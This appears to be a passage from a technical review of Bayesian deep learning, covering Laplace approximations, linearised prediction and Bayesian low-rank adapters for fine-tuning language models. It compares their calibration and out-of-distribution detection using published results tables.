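In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of discarding correlations between weights in a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing. It hardly changed the negative log-likelihood on test images, which was 0.285 with the full matrix, 0.282 with Kronecker factors and 0.302 with a diagonal matrix. But it made the network worse at detecting unfamiliar images, which were digits, letters and Japanese characters. The full matrix had an AUROC of 0.876 on this task, and the other two had 0.836 and 0.832.

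### Predicting with the linearised network

Drawing weight settings from a Gaussian over the weights and averaging the real network's predictions can fail badly. Foong and colleagues had already found that MacKay's linear formula did better in regression. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) explained why and extended the idea to classification. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian for a network that is linear in its weights, so anyone who uses it has computed a posterior for the linearised network and should predict with that network too.

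Their example is a classifier with activation $5\tanh(wx+b)$, trained on labels that switch from 0 to 1 at $x=0$. HMC samples only positive slopes $w$, but the Gaussian approximation is symmetric and also gives probability to negative ones. Suppose the most probable weights are $w=1$ and $b=0$, and a draw from the Gaussian gives $w=-1$ and $b=0$. At $x=2$, the original network then gives class 1 a probability of 0.008, which contradicts the training labels. The linearised network extrapolates linearly from the most probable weights and gives 0.97 for the same draw.

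The effect was dramatic on CIFAR-10. The second and third rows of the table use the same Gaussian over the weights, and the unfamiliar images were house numbers:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.9% | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Gaussian, real network | 21.7% | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Gaussian, linearised network | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| Linearised network as a Gaussian process | 81.0% | 0.017 | 0.820 |

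Linearising the network restored the accuracy and improved detection, but the calibration error was still higher than the ordinary network's. The method in the last row avoids the Kronecker factorisation by working with covariances between images, but it uses only 3,200 training images to estimate the uncertainty. Immer and colleagues attribute its good calibration to the correlations it keeps. The linearised network did better than sampling from the original network on all eight small classification problems, but it had a better log-likelihood than ordinary training on only three.

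### Treating only the last layer

To show that the Laplace approximation deserved wider use, Daxberger and colleagues released a software library that applies it to a trained network. By default, the library treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, approximates the curvature with Kronecker factors, and sets the prior's width by maximising the evidence, which requires no validation data. Its predictions use a multi-class extension of MacKay's moderated output and take about as long as an ordinary network's.

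The table compares methods on a residual network for CIFAR-10. The confidence and AUROC are averages over three sets of unfamiliar images:

| Method | Memory | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11 MB | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Laplace, last layer | 12 MB | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Variational, independent weights | 22 MB | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| Ensemble of five | 55 MB | 65.4% | 0.940 |
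| Mini-batch Monte Carlo | 132 MB | 69.4% | 0.906 |

The Laplace approximation adds by far the least computation to a single network. It lowered confidence on unfamiliar images, but it separated them from familiar ones no better than the single network did, and on MNIST its AUROC was slightly lower (0.962 against 0.965). The ensemble was the only method in the table that clearly improved detection.

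The results for calibration were better. On ordinary test images, the default version had the lowest expected calibration error of all the methods. On rotated digits and corrupted photographs, it was competitive with the ensemble. A variant with a full covariance matrix for the last layer did best on those images, but its calibration on ordinary images was slightly worse.

Daxberger and colleagues then tested realistic shifts: tumour images from new hospitals, satellite pictures from other regions and years, online comments about other groups of people, reviews by new customers, and estimates of wealth in other countries. The last-layer approximation was much better calibrated than the single network. It was about as well calibrated as ensembles and, on the four classification problems, as temperature scaling. However, the ensembles were makeshift combinations of published networks that other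 researchers had trained in different ways.

### Whether all the weights need to be uncertain

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) argues that treating only some of a network's weights as uncertain need not be a compromise made to save computation. Across eight data sets and four inference methods, making every weight uncertain brought no systematic benefit, and partly random networks sometimes did better. The paper also proves that partly random networks can approximate any conditional distribution of outputs given inputs. Foong and colleagues had used a similar idea, letting a single random weight supply all the variance of a network with two hidden layers.

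As with the proofs for two hidden layers, inference may not find such a distribution, and it matters which weights are treated as uncertain. In the two-weight model with a hundred measurements at $x=1$, if $w_0$ is fixed at its most probable value and only $w_1$ is uncertain, the error bars at $x=1$, $0$ and $-1$ are 0.10, zero and 0.10. The correct values are 0.10, 0.71 and 1.41. Treating only the difference $w_0-w_1$ as uncertain would give nearly correct error bars, because the data do not constrain it. In a large network, the user rarely knows which combination of weights the data leave unconstrained.

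### Low-rank adapters

Most users adapt a pretrained language model to their own task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small data set. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this affordable by leaving every pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adding a product of two thin matrices:

$$h=W_0a+BAa$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the layer's input $a$ to a few numbers, typically eight, and $B$ expands them again. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while its adapter has 65,536. Training starts with $B=0$, so the adapter initially leaves the model's output unchanged.

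Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to the adapters alone. Their main model was LLaMA2-7B, with 7 billion pretrained weights and about 6 million adapter weights. One of the two Kronecker factors was too large to store in full, because it is as big as the original weight matrix, so they stored a low-rank version of that factor. They made predictions with the linearised network. The method increased the memory needed for fine-tuning by at most 5 percent and the time by 2 to 14 percent.

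Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, instead learned the uncertainty during fine-tuning, with a version of Bayes by Backprop. Each entry of $A$ has an independent Gaussian distribution, and $B$ has no uncertainty. Within a layer, weights in the full matrix can therefore be correlated only if they multiply the same input, because only those weights depend on the same entries of $A$. The approximation leaves out correlations between weights in a layer that multiply different inputs, and a correlation of that kind makes the error bar grow in the two-weight model.

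### Calibration on the training task

Both groups fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-false questions and read off the probabilities of the possible answers. The table gives the expected calibration error that Yang and colleagues found on five of them, in percent:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble of three | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
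| Winogrande, small | 31.2 | 24.7 | 22.8 | 2.1 |
| Winogrande, medium | 23.0 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Treating all the adapters as uncertain helped far more than treating only the last layer as uncertain, unlike with the image classifiers of 2021. Correlations between weights mattered again, since a diagonal Hessian, which ignores them, gave no consistent improvement.

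Ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline, however. Winogrande questions have two possible answers, so a model that always gives each answer a probability of 50 percent has a negative log-likelihood of 0.69. The fine-tuned model scored 3.15 on the small version. Laplace reduced this to 0.60 with an accuracy of 67 percent, but giving every chosen answer a probability of 67 percent would have scored 0.63. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence on all questions, which temperature scaling can also do.

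Yang and colleagues tested this by setting aside a fifth of the training data for validation. Laplace had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on five of the six tasks and a better log-likelihood on all six, though only by 0.01 to 0.05. Its remaining practical advantage is that setting its prior requires only the training data, which helps when examples are scarce.

Wang and colleagues report that variational training, with predictions averaged over ten draws of the weights, also lowered the calibration error, from 29.8 to 9.4 percent on the small Winogrande set and from 13.1 to 3.6 percent on ARC-Easy. When they discarded the uncertainty and predicted with the average weights, about 40 to 50 percent of the improvement on each task remained, so much of it came from noise during training. Their comparison with Laplace is unreliable because their rerun of that method had a calibration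 error of 33.3 percent on ARC-Easy, where Yang and colleagues had obtained 5.4 percent.

### Calibration on other tasks

To test the adapters under shift, Yang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, which consists of elementary science questions, and gave it other questions. The ARC sets are also science questions, while the other four subjects come from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions with four options each. The calibration errors are in percent:

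| Test questions | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, ensemble | Calibration error, Laplace | Accuracy, Laplace | Negative log-likelihood, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 15.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 78.5% | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 69.2% | 0.90 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 45.1% | 1.35 |
| Health | 34.2 | 31.0 | 17.9 | 49.1% | 1.50 |
| Law | 35.2 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 37.3% | 1.74 |
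| Engineering | 38.4 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 39.1% | 1.58 |

The Laplace model was the best calibrated on every subject, so the benefit carried over to new questions, but the model was still miscalibrated. Assigning a probability of 25 percent to each of four options gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, and the Laplace model did worse than that on health, law and engineering. In law, it answered 37 percent of the questions correctly, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 62 percent.

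Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their variational adapters had lower negative log-likelihoods than an ensemble of three on both ARC sets. The ensemble, a simpler method, had lower ones on college chemistry (1.28 against 1.38) and college physics (1.39 against 1.46), where the questions differed most from the training task.

### Larger models and a common benchmark

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the resources the adapters need or make them more flexible. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that variational training in the style of Wang and colleagues needs 1.4 times as many trained parameters as plain adapters. Its own method confines the uncertainty to a much smaller subspace. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested models of 7 to 30 billion weights. They report that calibration error fell by 84 percent in the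 best case and that training took about 1.2 times as much computation.

*BaLoRA* (2026) uses a small additional network to adjust the amount of noise in the adapters for each input. This could let uncertainty vary more freely, but whether it rises for unfamiliar inputs depends on what the additional network has learned to output for such inputs. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) averages over ten random masks instead of over Gaussian weights.

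Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared the main methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and on versions with 2 to 8 billion that also accept images. They criticise the usual question sets because current models learn almost nothing from fine-tuning on them. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent. On such sets, Bayesian fine-tuning amounts to a computationally demanding way of recalibrating a model, and temperature scaling did about as well on OpenBookQA at every model size.

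The size of the training set mattered more. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on nested versions of Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores with few examples, but the differences disappeared as the training set grew. We would expect this if the adapters capture epistemic uncertainty about the task, but a small training set also produces more overconfidence for any method to correct.

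The test outside the training data used medical images with added noise. At the highest noise level, ordinarily fine-tuned models made wrong predictions with low entropy, meaning high confidence, while Laplace and the variational methods were much less certain. Temperature scaling was competitive here as well.

The Bayesian methods had their clearest advantage when models chose which examples to label. Each model started with ten labelled examples of a task that asks which formula matches a plotted curve, then repeatedly requested labels for ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached better log-likelihoods than the ordinary models. Temperature scaling helps little in this test because it barely changes which examples look most uncertain. However, the Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information and the others by total entropy, so part of the difference may come from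 the selection rule. The subspace method of 2025, which largely the same group had developed, performed best.

Laplace did worse than in earlier work. It needed far more memory at prediction time than any other method, and the gap widened for larger models. The small overhead that Yang and colleagues had reported was for fine-tuning. Linearised prediction needs the gradient of every output with respect to the adapter weights for each new input, which probably explains the difference. The sampling methods need ten passes through the whole model for each answer. For users who mainly want a calibrated classifier, Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling.

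### What the fixed weights leave out

Supporters value Bayesian methods for more than calibration. *laplax* (2025), a software package for Laplace approximations, cites Papamarkou and colleagues (2024) for the view that Bayesian modelling offers principled approaches to several open problems of deep learning, including overconfidence, the forgetting of old tasks and the use of prior knowledge. Daxberger and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on forgetting. Their network learned ten versions of MNIST in sequence and kept an accuracy of around 96 percent when each Laplace posterior served as the prior for the next task. However, high accuracy does not establish consistent updating, and Laplace later failed a test of consistent updating in experiments by Pituk and colleagues.

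The most basic doubt about Bayesian adapters is that they represent uncertainty about only a small addition to the model, since every draw has the same pretrained weights. Suppose those weights alone produce an activation of 6 in favour of a wrong answer, and the adapters add uncertainty with a standard deviation of 1. MacKay's moderation then lowers the model's confidence only from 0.998 to 0.994. If the error comes from what the model learned, or failed to learn, in pretraining, most draws will produce the same error.

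Yang and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that pretraining uses so much data that a Bayesian treatment would add little. They also argue that large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated and become overconfident when fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. This is a good reason to start with the adapters, but even a huge training set leaves some questions uncovered. The results on law and engineering are consistent with this worry, though they could reflect either errors in the pretrained weights or a poor approximation to the adapters' posterior.

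Most of this evidence also comes from questions with a short list of possible answers. Wang and colleagues say that applying their method to generating free text, which is what users of language models mostly ask for, remains an open problem.
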